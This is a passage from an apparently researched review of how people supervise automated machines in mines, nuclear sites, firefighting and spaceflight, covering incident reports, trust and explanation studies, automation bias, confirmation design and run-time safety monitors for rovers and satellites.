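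After each drive, people rated how well they understood the system, how far they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The average score was 4.66 out of 7 with the warning and 3.90 without it, although the car had the same fault both times. That may be a sensible reaction, because a machine that reports its faults is safer to depend on than one that doesn't. Heavy traffic lowered the score when there was a warning but made no difference when there wasn't. The share of people who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 to 28 per cent over the session.

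Despite its title, the paper reports trust, not safety outcomes. Correa-Jullian and colleagues left reaction times and crashes to future work, so the results cannot show whether people with more trust were slower to take over. The participants were 19 to 39 years old and experienced a failure on every test drive, whereas an astronaut trains for years and may supervise a machine for months before it fails. Designers can therefore learn little from the fall in trust about how a crew would react.

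The drivers could also brake directly. If a warning comes five seconds before a collision, a driver who takes two seconds to react has three seconds left to brake. Someone on Earth watching a lunar rover would need at least six seconds to see the same warning, react and get a command to the rover, which would hit the obstacle before it began to slow down.

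## Supervising machines from outside the danger zone

The surest way to protect people in mines, nuclear plants and burning buildings is to keep them out. So the supervisor of a machine in these places, unlike a driver who has to take over an automated car, often works elsewhere and depends on what the machine's sensors and the radio link can send.

A bulldozer driver in the cab hears the engine strain, feels the blade hit rock and judges distance with two eyes. She also knows the site from driving across it that morning. In a control room she has flat pictures from a few cameras, often with no sound or vibration, and she may not learn that someone has moved a bank of earth unless they tell her. Designers can restore some of what she has lost. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder et al., 2022) describes an Austrian project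 on firefighting robots that planned a stereo camera array with a view in every direction. But extra views help only if the supervisor looks at them, and she may have several machines to watch.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used the title word for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

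machines per person = (time a machine can work unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1

If a machine can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 machines. While the first machine works alone, she has time to give one minute to each of the nine others. If a robot needs constant steering, its time alone is zero, so she can supervise only that one. Frering and colleagues wrote in 2022 that emergency crews mainly used robots of this kind.

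An operator supervising ten machines would be busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, she should supervise no more than seven machines.

The formula also assumes that machines need attention one at a time. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that it requires the operator to answer every request instantly, never sit idle while a machine needs her, and always turn to the right machine. In practice, requests can overlap. If each of ten machines independently needs attention one minute in ten, two or more will need it at the same moment about 26 per cent of the time. A shared fault can cause longer waits. If a radio mast fails and stops all ten, and each takes a minute to deal with, the last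 machine waits nine minutes before the operator starts on it.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

machines per person = time unattended / (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

Adding two minutes of waiting to each intervention lowers the estimate from ten machines to 9/3 + 1 = 4. The formula treats waiting as though it used up the operator's attention. That is fair if she spends the two minutes looking at the wrong screen, but a machine in a queue is waiting while she helps another one, and the formula has already counted that work. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many machines someone could run.

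Even the revised formula can't describe a simultaneous failure, because it uses averages. An average wait of two minutes could mean that every machine waits two minutes, or that nine get help immediately and the tenth waits twenty. A long wait may cost only money if the machine has stopped in a safe place, but it could kill someone if the machine is still moving.

### Most of the waiting came from not noticing

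Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military aircraft. The aircraft flew by themselves, but the operators had to change their routes when threats appeared and give the commands to arm and fire weapons. The groups had different amounts of help from scheduling software.

Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Failure to notice accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, and by 36 per cent even with the most automated software. One version of the software showed when the operator would be busy and suggested changes to the schedule, but people became so absorbed in perfecting the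 schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

With only three people per version, the differences between versions could be due to the individuals. Everyone supervised exactly four aircraft, so the researchers calculated the effect on capacity without observing how anyone coped with more. They also assumed that people who were doing nothing had not noticed a problem, but some might have been thinking hard without touching the mouse.

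If the general pattern is right, reducing waiting time would do more than faster controls to let one person supervise more machines. In the example with two minutes of waiting, halving the intervention time raises the capacity from 4 to 4.6, while halving the waiting time raises it to 5.5.

### Keeping people and driverless trucks apart

Mines with driverless vehicles rely mainly on keeping people and machines apart. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), tells mines to separate driverless vehicles from crewed ones where possible and to control who enters the autonomous area. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles and calls for machines to shut down safely if part of the system fails.

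Control-room staff direct the trucks and release roads for them to use. Fully Loaded quotes the state's regulator as saying that some of these staff work at the mines and others in Perth, and that "it is critical that local conditions are verified". The 2015 code does not apply to remote operations centres, so it gives little guidance on how someone in Perth should verify those conditions. The regulator later told Mining Monthly that it was reviewing the code.

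A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales shows how a supervisor can miss a danger even when watching only three machines. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reports that three bulldozers were pushing earth on 27 May 2019, each along its own strip. A trainee controlled them from a trailer while an experienced operator supervised. The screen showed four camera views of the dozer the trainee had selected and two small views of each of the others. Behind the strips, a man was driving a 120-tonne excavator, separated from the dozers by a bank of earth.

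At about 1.40 pm one dozer stopped pushing, and the trainee switched to it to find the fault. Another dozer, about 50 metres away, was reversing along its strip. The excavator driver had passed the end of the bank and entered that strip, thinking that all the dozers had moved to the other end of the site during his meal break. The dozer hit the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways and kept hitting it as it continued toward its programmed position. It stopped after 14 seconds, when its tracks slipped and the software registered a fault. The driver was unhurt. He had tried to call the control room, but other people were using the radio channel.

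The dozers could make 12 passes before the system required the operator to reconnect, but a dozer can work unattended for that long only if nobody gets in its way. The capacity formula might therefore understate the load of supervising three of them. Once the excavator entered the strip, the safe time fell to seconds, and nothing alerted the trainee to the change. A driver in the dozer's cab would probably have felt the first impact and braked.

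The mine also had two electronic boundaries. The outer one raised an alarm if a tracked vehicle crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer from leaving. Neither could help, because the excavator was already inside both. Its tracking system was also out of order.

The mine's risk assessment had identified collision-avoidance equipment as a possible safeguard, but the mine decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it fitted the excavator with a system that stops any dozer within 20 metres. Everyone who enters the area now also carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres. A worker there can stop the dozers without asking anyone, unlike an astronaut on the space station's robot arm.

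In Western Australia, a driverless truck hit a water cart while following its instructions. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control room had told the truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, had a display for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where it was going and didn't expect the turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not avoid it. The driver suffered minor injuries. PACE Today reports that the accident happened at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine, the year before the code came out.

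People still get past the barriers. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) records two unauthorised vehicles entering an autonomous zone in the first week of June. The government also reports that, later that month, a loaded driverless truck stopped about three metres from a light vehicle that had entered its path. The truck's own sensors and brakes seem to have prevented a collision after measures to keep the vehicles apart had failed.

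These reports cannot show whether driverless mines are safer than ordinary ones, because they omit the hours worked and the number of accidents avoided by removing drivers. The question is also in dispute at Escondida, a copper mine in Chile. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* that the union saw a huge risk to workers, while BHP said that one of the two accidents had exposed nobody to danger.

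### Nuclear robots that nobody can fetch

Nuclear sites have to separate workers from the hazard more strictly than mines do. Workers handle some radioactive material with mechanical arms from behind thick shielding, and send robots into areas they can't enter themselves. Mechanical arms can let the operator feel some of an object's resistance, but with many robots the operator has to judge contact from a camera image, and radiation can damage the camera.

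In October 2011, operators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors had melted down earlier that year, lost contact with a survey robot called Quince after its communication cable failed inside the Unit 2 reactor building, and they had to leave it there. In 2015 the plant's owner, TEPCO, abandoned another robot that had got stuck inside the Unit 1 containment vessel, after cutting its cable.

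Abandoning a robot is acceptable when nobody is near it, but the wreck may block the next one's route. Operators therefore have to plan a robot's return before sending it in, much as NASA's planners write a rescue plan for every position on the robot arm. A robot's cable can carry power and signals through thick walls that block radio, but it can also snag.

TEPCO first tried to collect melted fuel from Unit 2 in August 2024, but stopped before the device reached the fuel because workers had put the pipes used to push the device in the wrong order. In September the device's cameras stopped sending pictures, so TEPCO halted the work again and later replaced the cameras. In November it recovered a sample of about 0.7 grams, out of an estimated 880 tonnes of fuel debris in the three reactors. It collected a second small sample in April 2025.

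The first delay came from a mistake in preparing the equipment by hand, which remote control could not have prevented. The team could stop for weeks after each fault because the device and the debris could safely be left in place. An operator at Fukushima who isn't sure what a picture shows can often leave the robot where it is and ask a colleague, which a firefighter usually can't do.

### When a robot refuses to help

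Firefighters and search teams have to enter the hazard themselves when someone is trapped, even if robots go with them. Team members are often in different rooms, so each has information the others lack. A robot may have found an injured person a firefighter can't see, while the firefighter knows how fast the fire is spreading. If she calls the robot and it doesn't come, she can't tell whether it has a good reason, has failed, or is pursuing the wrong goal.

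In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), from the universities of Bristol and Birmingham, studied this situation with a computer game. They had 38 people search a burning building with a robot for about 20 minutes. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a request because it was helping someone leave the building, which the players could not see. It told 19 players only "I'm busy" and told the other 19 that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases it was available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same.

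The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points.

| Moment | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but players who received it had almost returned to their earlier level by the end. The difference between the groups was then statistically significant. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal first and think about the reason later.

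A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, supports this much less clearly. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without an explanation and by 5.79 with one. Webb and colleagues treat the results as different because only the first drop was statistically significant, but the drops are nearly the same size. They also used a test designed for two separate groups, although the same players gave both scores. Both drops might have been significant under a test for repeated scores. On individual questions, ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork rose with the explanation and fell without it, which fits the in-game result better.

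The two messages differed in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt, while the longer message also included the detail that the robot couldn't come "right now". A third group that received a polite refusal without a reason would have helped separate the explanation's effect from that of politeness.

It is also unclear whether a firefighter should trust the robot more after such a message. The reason given in the game was true, but players could not check it, and a false one would probably have had the same effect. In a real fire, the robot could send a picture of the person it was helping, or a commander could confirm the report with someone nearby. The game also could not show whether people who lost trust in the robot would stop calling it, because players needed it for some of the fires.

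### When someone has to go back in

People in a mine normally rely for safety on staying out of the area where autonomous machines work, and they have to use judgement when they enter it. A breakdown may force them to go in, because a stopped haul truck can block a road and is too valuable to leave there.

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a case in Western Australia in which a communications trailer failed and several vehicles lost contact with the control system. Two driverless trucks stopped, and the mine sent two workers to drive them away manually. Staff believed that none of the driverless trucks could restart on their own, so they began deactivating vehicles in the area.

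The two trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby, not the trucks themselves, had lost contact, and the system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, the zone disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous task as the workers were about to climb aboard. Each truck sounded its horn twice before moving. One worker got into the cab of the first truck and took control, and the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

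The trucks were stationary but not safe, because a change elsewhere could set them moving. Lights on each truck showed which mode it was in, but the workers did not check them. DMIRS, the state's mining regulator, thought earlier communication faults might have made the workers less wary. The regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable on the spot. It also suggested that mines consider moving stopped trucks by remote control, so nobody has to board them. Remote control needs a communications link too, so this would not help after every loss of communications.

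During routine work, people can easily break a rule about boarding driverless vehicles. In December 2025, a worker who lubricates machinery boarded a driverless truck without the required protection, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025).

The control room's workload also changes when someone enters the danger zone. A truck that can normally run unattended for nine minutes can't safely do so near a person on foot unless a device on the truck or the person will stop it in time. Without one, the operator must either shut down the nearby machines or watch them continuously, and watching even one continuously leaves her no time for the others.

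At a nuclear site, managers can weigh the value of repairing a machine against the radiation dose a worker would receive, and may decide to abandon it. A rescue team usually can't wait for that analysis. In an emergency at a driverless mine, the team has to enter an area designed to keep people out. Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, mines need procedures for isolating the area and shutting down the machines. Rescuers should understand the system and the controls they need before they go in, and someone from the autonomous mining team should brief them and may have to escort them. Unless the mine has practised this, rescuers could be held up at the gate because the people who know how to make the trucks safe are in a distant control room.

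## Displays, explanations and training that help people notice errors

A supervisor in a distant control room sees only what the machine's designers chose to show her. A better display can make a fault visible, but it won't help if she has stopped looking or can no longer do the job herself. Designers have other remedies for those problems, but most take time and some annoy supervisors.

### What, why and what next

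*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes three levels of information that a display can give about an automated system. They correspond to the three parts of situation awareness.

- *Level 1* is what the machine is doing, including its goal and plan. The screen shows that the rover will pass the boulder on the left.
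- *Level 2* is why. The screen shows that the rover rejected the right-hand side because the slope there is too steep.
- *Level 3* is what the machine expects to happen next, and how uncertain it is. The screen shows that the rover should pass the astronaut at a distance of 3 metres, give or take 2.

Each level can reveal a different mistake. At level 1, a crewmate who knows that the astronaut is about to walk left can reject the plan. At level 2, she may notice that the "slope" is only a shadow. At level 3, she learns that the rover might come within a metre of the astronaut, which an estimate of just "3 metres" would have hidden. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, explain that such displays are supposed to calibrate trust by showing more of a system's inner workings in simplified form.

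Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with help from software that recommended plans. The software was wrong on three of every eight missions because it lacked information that the participants had. As the display added levels, participants made better decisions and trusted the software more, with no increase in workload or response time.

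That is a good result, but people have a strong reason to read the display when the software is wrong so often. If the software were wrong once in 1,000 missions, they might stop reading even a well-designed display.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate idea of how a system works if it keeps learning and its abilities change. A crewmate who learned last month that the rover avoids soft ground may not know that an update has changed this, so the display has to show her the change.

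### Rerouting an astronaut on the Moon

Wu, Hwang and Bietz, in *NEREUS*, describe a prototype navigation aid for moonwalks. Maps made from lunar orbit miss small obstacles, so a planned route may turn out to be blocked. The prototype is mainly for a flight controller on Earth, who would pass the new route to the astronaut. It is meant to work like this:

1. The astronaut's camera picks up a hazard. The software outlines it in red on the map and alerts the controller.
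2. If the controller approves, the software searches for new routes, adding a penalty for dangerous ground. It repeats the search with larger and smaller penalties to get a range of routes.
3. A second model estimates the probability that the astronaut will get back to base by each route, using factors such as energy and oxygen consumption.
4. The screen shows the shortest route, the safest one and a compromise. The controller chooses one, or draws another for the software to assess.

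To find the compromise, the software gives each route a cost:

cost = α × time + (1 − α) × risk

The controller can set α anywhere from 0, where only risk counts, to 1, where only time counts. The software selects the route with the lower combined score. Suppose a direct route scores 0.4 for time and 0.5 for risk, while a detour scores 0.7 and 0.3. With α at 0.5, the combined scores are 0.45 for the direct route and 0.50 for the detour, so the software selects the direct route. With α at 0.3, they are 0.47 and 0.42, so it selects the detour. A controller who sees only the label "balanced" can't tell how much the software has increased the danger to save time.

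The design covers all three of Chen's levels. The map shows the hazard and the proposed routes (level 1), and a short text describes each route's risks (level 2). Trend lines show how oxygen and battery charge should change along the way, and cross-hatching and dashed lines mark ground where the data are incomplete (level 3).

Testing so far has been very limited. Wu and colleagues interviewed nine specialists during the design, then watched people work through the screens in four 45-minute Zoom sessions. Participants rated their trust at 6.0 out of 7 on average and their frustration at 1.5. Four sessions are too few for these averages to mean much. The results also include no comparison with current methods or measure of whether anyone caught a bad route.

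The sessions did reveal problems with the design. Participants overlooked the oxygen and battery readings, which were underneath other panels, and said that the bars summarising risk influenced their choice most. This makes errors hard to catch, because if the model used a wrong oxygen figure, the risk bar would be wrong too, and the reading that could expose the mistake would be out of sight. Participants also disagreed about what terms such as "time margin" meant.

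Wu and colleagues plan to test the prototype in live simulations with expert operators and are developing a headset version for astronauts. A headset has less space than a control-room screen, so its designers will have to leave out even more information.

### Explanations that help

An explanation gives someone level 2 information, but she may not be able to tell whether it is correct. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of explanation in a spaceflight simulator and set out to assess performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference together. Assessing them together is sensible because an explanation could easily improve some and harm others.

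Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, had 30 people diagnose anomalies with an AI agent. Each person worked with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. People performed better and reported more trust, awareness and confidence when they had explanations.

The agent's accuracy affected people's performance but had no significant effect on their trust. The experiment split only 30 people into three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference. If the result is right, people trusted the worst agent almost as much as the best, which means their trust was poorly calibrated.

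In a later experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) gave people simulated spacecraft faults and an AI agent called Daphne, whose diagnoses were sometimes uncertain. In one session Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed version helped them most in those cases.

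Explanations can also make work feel easier. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that heat maps, which highlight the areas that influenced the AI, reduced mental workload, especially for less experienced controllers. Some experienced controllers preferred an AI that gave no explanations. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which reviewed 20 papers on explanations, reports that explanations slowed people down in some studies, and that showing several kinds at once could increase mental load.

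### Explanations of wrong answers

A wrong answer may be more convincing when it comes with an explanation the person can't check. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some received only its prediction and confidence. Others also received a written explanation from a large language model or one of two kinds of visual explanation.

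The table shows how much the AI's advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Images | Prediction and confidence only | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (10 images) | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong (2 images) | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All 12 images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The written explanation was better overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised scores by 4.8 points on each of the ten images the AI got right and lowered scores by 6.5 on each of the two it got wrong, a total gain of 48 points against a loss of 13. The bare prediction would be the better choice if an error on the images the AI got wrong mattered more than about 3.7 times as much as an error on the others. The difference could easily be that large in hazardous work, where following a bad route may kill someone, while refusing a good one may only waste ten minutes.

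Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a picture. The doctors benefited most from the AI's prediction alone and resisted wrong advice fairly well. In the university's account of the research, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's view that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

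That is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Experience isn't a reliable defence either, because wrong advice misled even the experienced radiologists in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues.

Other medical studies had similar results. In a randomised trial of 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over none. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine chest X-rays and found that explanations in words led to over-reliance. Combining the words with a map of the important parts of the image worked best, perhaps because the map showed people where to look.

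Explanations may help more in spacecraft diagnosis than in skin diagnosis because a spacecraft operator can compare the reasons with her instruments. If an AI diagnoses a pump failure from falling pressure, she can check the pressure. A beginner who reads that a mole is "asymmetrical" may not know how much asymmetry matters. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing the two kinds of task, but it suggests that an explanation should point to evidence the person can inspect.

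### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can reduce automation bias by asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who were asked to find lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Some made their own choice and then saw the AI's. Others had to wait for its suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it.

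People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more from the designs than others did, so the operators who most need help may benefit least.

Xu and colleagues found support for the same idea among lay people and doctors. When the AI was wrong, people did worse if they saw its advice before making their own decision.

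People who make their own judgement first can also notice when a software agent contradicts it, which gives them a reason to ask questions. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* reports that experts working with an agent under time pressure rarely asked it for an explanation, and when they did, it was usually because the agent had contradicted their initial decision.

Forming a judgement takes time, though. If it takes a crewmate 40 seconds and the rover proposes 30 detours an hour, she will spend 20 minutes of every hour on it. If the rover has to turn within five seconds, she won't have time to form one. The method suits slow decisions with serious consequences, such as choosing a new route for an astronaut. The crewmate also needs the camera pictures, because a judgement based only on the rover's map will repeat the map's mistakes.

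### A second check has to be independent

In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews made as many automation-related errors as people working alone. The benefit of adding a second person to check the first depends on whether the two make their mistakes independently.

Suppose each person misses a tenth of the machine's wrong proposals. If they judge independently, both will miss only 1 in 100. But if the second person simply adopts the first person's answer 80 per cent of the time, the share they both miss is

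0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082,

or about 8 in 100. The second person has then removed less than a fifth of the errors.

The second person should decide before hearing the first person's answer, preferably using a different source of information, to keep the check independent. For a rover's route, one person could use the rover's map while the other used the astronaut's camera. This takes twice the labour and causes delays whenever the two disagree. In a crew of four with two people outside, it would occupy both people left inside.

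### Ten minutes of manual work

Independent judgements and second checks do not keep an operator in practice at the task. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested briefly handing the task back to the operator. Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, all participants were poor at detecting the automation's failures.

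Some participants then had to watch the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. For one group this happened automatically, and for another only if the person had been monitoring poorly. Both groups caught significantly more failures afterwards than people who had used the automation throughout. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it didn't test whether the benefit would last for a whole shift.

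The operator's workload rises during manual periods, and each handover can cause confusion. Designers should therefore schedule these periods for times when a mistake would do little harm. For example, a crewmate could mark obstacles by hand while the rover is far from anyone, but not while it is passing an astronaut.

Manual practice should include mental tasks as well as steering. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' aircraft control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

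These results partly contradict Bainbridge's expectation that physical skill would fade. But the pilots had learned to fly by hand long before the test, and a crew trained on automation from the start might have much less skill to retain. For a rover supervisor, ten minutes of driving along a route the software had chosen would probably not exercise the skills most at risk.

### Telling people about failures and letting them happen

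Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but were no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. A trained person can question a wrong instruction, but she has to remember to check for problems herself when the aid gives no alert.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid might fail, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who saw the failures later looked at more of the information needed to check its advice. With so few people, it is hard to tell how many wrong decisions the extra checking would prevent.

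Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts, because neither retested people after months of successful automation. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier studies of trained skills in general. It found almost no loss immediately after training, but a drop of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. After that long, a typical person would do worse than roughly nine in ten people who had just finished training.

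The habit of checking may fade faster than a skill, because each success gives people a little less reason to check. In the earlier numerical example of Guo and Yang's model, trust took 30 successes to recover from one failure. A crewmate who used a rover ten times a day would regain her trust in it in three days. Those numbers were invented, but they suggest that a single failure in a course on Earth would do little to keep a crew alert months later on the Moon. Short refreshers during the mission would make more sense.

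Training can also make people too suspicious. If the rover fails in half the exercises but only once in 1,000 real drives, a crewmate may learn to distrust it and drive it by hand. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling her that failures are more common in the exercises and giving her the best estimate of the real rate. They should also vary the failures, because someone who has only seen the rover miss a rock may not think to check its reported position.

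### When a confirmation button becomes a reflex

Designers often add a button that the operator must press to confirm a dangerous command. This can catch a slip, such as pressing the wrong key. It is much less useful against a bad recommendation, because an operator who believes the recommendation will confirm it.

Frequent requests for confirmation also teach people to confirm without thinking. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about a prescription but lets them continue. Doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since the alerts were often irrelevant, but repeatedly dismissing irrelevant alerts gets doctors into the habit of overriding them without thinking.

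A design change to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, made a safety check easy to complete by reflex. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that operators originally had to type in treatment settings they had already made by hand beside the patient, which provided an independent comparison. When they complained that this took too long, the manufacturer let them copy each setting by pressing the return key, so they could complete the check with a quick series of key presses.

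The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software faults caused the overdoses, but the machine also paused often for minor faults, and operators could resume treatment with a single key. In one 1986 accident, the operator pressed that key after an unfamiliar error message, as she had done many times without harm, and the patient received a second overdose.

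An operator can check carefully only if she has few things to confirm. Suppose she confirms 200 commands in a shift, and one command in 1,000 is wrong. At ten seconds per command, she would spend 33 minutes per shift checking, or nearly three hours for each wrong command. If half of the wrong commands are among the 20 riskiest in each shift, confirming only those 20 would take just over three minutes per shift, or about 33 minutes for each wrong command among them. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining half.

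The wording of a request may matter too. In one experiment, a software agent told some people what it "thinks" a target is, and told others that it had already "marked" the target. People who received the first kind of message showed the most distrust. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, which reports the experiment, suggests that this wording may have prompted people to wonder why, while the second kind may have been accepted at face value. That explanation is conjecture, but designers should be careful about phrases that make a proposal sound like a completed fact.

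An operator can approve a whole plan quickly and still be in control. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* describes a system in which a person states a goal and language models turn it into an ordered list of robot actions. Other software checks the list, and the robots move only after the person reviews it and presses "Go". In a small pilot, the process took an average of 198 seconds, compared with about 300 for manual planning, and people reported a low workload. The low workload could mean the list was easy to check, or that people barely checked it. To find out which, the researchers would have to put mistakes in some of the lists.

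A useful confirmation lets the person question the plan and change it. *Supporting human-agent communication for explainable planning in spatial-temporal planning problems* tested software that let people ask why a plan included something they did not want, and showed them an alternative. Participants found this useful, and some thought it was easier than editing the plan themselves. But correcting a plan one step at a time could feel monotonous, as though they were doing the planner's job. Another version let them change the objective instead, by stating what the plan should minimise.

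For the rover, a screen that shows only "Pass left?" and a button should become something closer to this:

| What the crewmate must see | What she must be able to change |
|---|---|
| The planned path and the astronaut's position | The path, by drawing another |
| The camera picture of the obstacle, and what the rover takes it to be | The classification, if the "boulder" is a shadow |
| At least one alternative, with its extra time and risk | The balance between speed and safety |
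| The expected distance from the astronaut, with its uncertainty | The minimum distance |
| The time left to decide, and what the rover will do if she doesn't answer | The deadline, by keeping the rover in a safe state |

The preview that operators on Earth use when moving spacewalkers meets part of this standard, because it shows where the spacewalker will end up before anything moves. Reading the rover's screen would take perhaps 20 seconds, so the rover must be able to wait safely for that long. If it can't, the crewmate will have to press the button before she has read the screen.

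## Built-in limits, override rules and tests of oversight

If a rover can't wait safely while a crewmate reads her screen, an automatic safeguard has to protect the astronaut beside it. The space station's robot arm has a simple one that stops the arm if its motion surges. For more complex controllers, engineers use *run-time assurance*, in which a separate, simpler program checks every command while the machine runs and changes or replaces the unsafe ones.

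### Keeping a safe state within reach

Suppose a rover must stay at least 2 metres from an astronaut. It is heading towards her at 1 metre per second and can slow by 0.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. Ten times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network too complex for anyone to verify, proposes a movement.
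2. The monitor predicts where the rover would be a tenth of a second later.
3. It calculates whether the rover could still stop outside the 2-metre limit from there.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors unchanged. If not, a backup controller brakes.

When the rover is 3.5 metres from the astronaut, the proposed movement would bring it to 3.4 metres. It needs only 3 metres (the limit plus the braking distance), so it carries on. At 3.05 metres, the same movement would bring it to 2.95 metres, so the backup immediately applies the brakes and the rover stops 2.05 metres from her. The monitor calculates only whether the rover can still reach a safe state, not whether the controller has a good plan. This calculation is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

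This arrangement is called *switching*, because control passes from one controller to another. The alternative is *filtering*, in which the software looks for a command that satisfies every safety limit and differs as little as possible from the proposed one. If the controller proposes a path 1.8 metres from the astronaut, a switching monitor stops the rover, while a filter could move the path 20 centimetres farther away and let the rover continue.

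Filtering interrupts the work less, but it can hide a bad controller. If the filter corrects every path, the crewmate sees the rover drive well and has no reason to suspect the controller. Bainbridge described the same problem in plants whose automation compensated for a fault until it no longer could. The crewmate therefore needs to see how often the filter corrects the path, as well as where the rover goes.

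### Learned controllers that came to depend on the monitor

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed both arrangements in a three-year programme called STARS, for satellites that inspect other spacecraft or dock with them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks trained in simulation and a monitor that could enforce 14 safety constraints at once. For example, a satellite had to slow down near its neighbour, keep its battery charged and avoid pointing its sensors at the Sun. It also had to stay on a path that would not cause a collision if its thrusters failed, so that it would remain safe even if nobody could command it.

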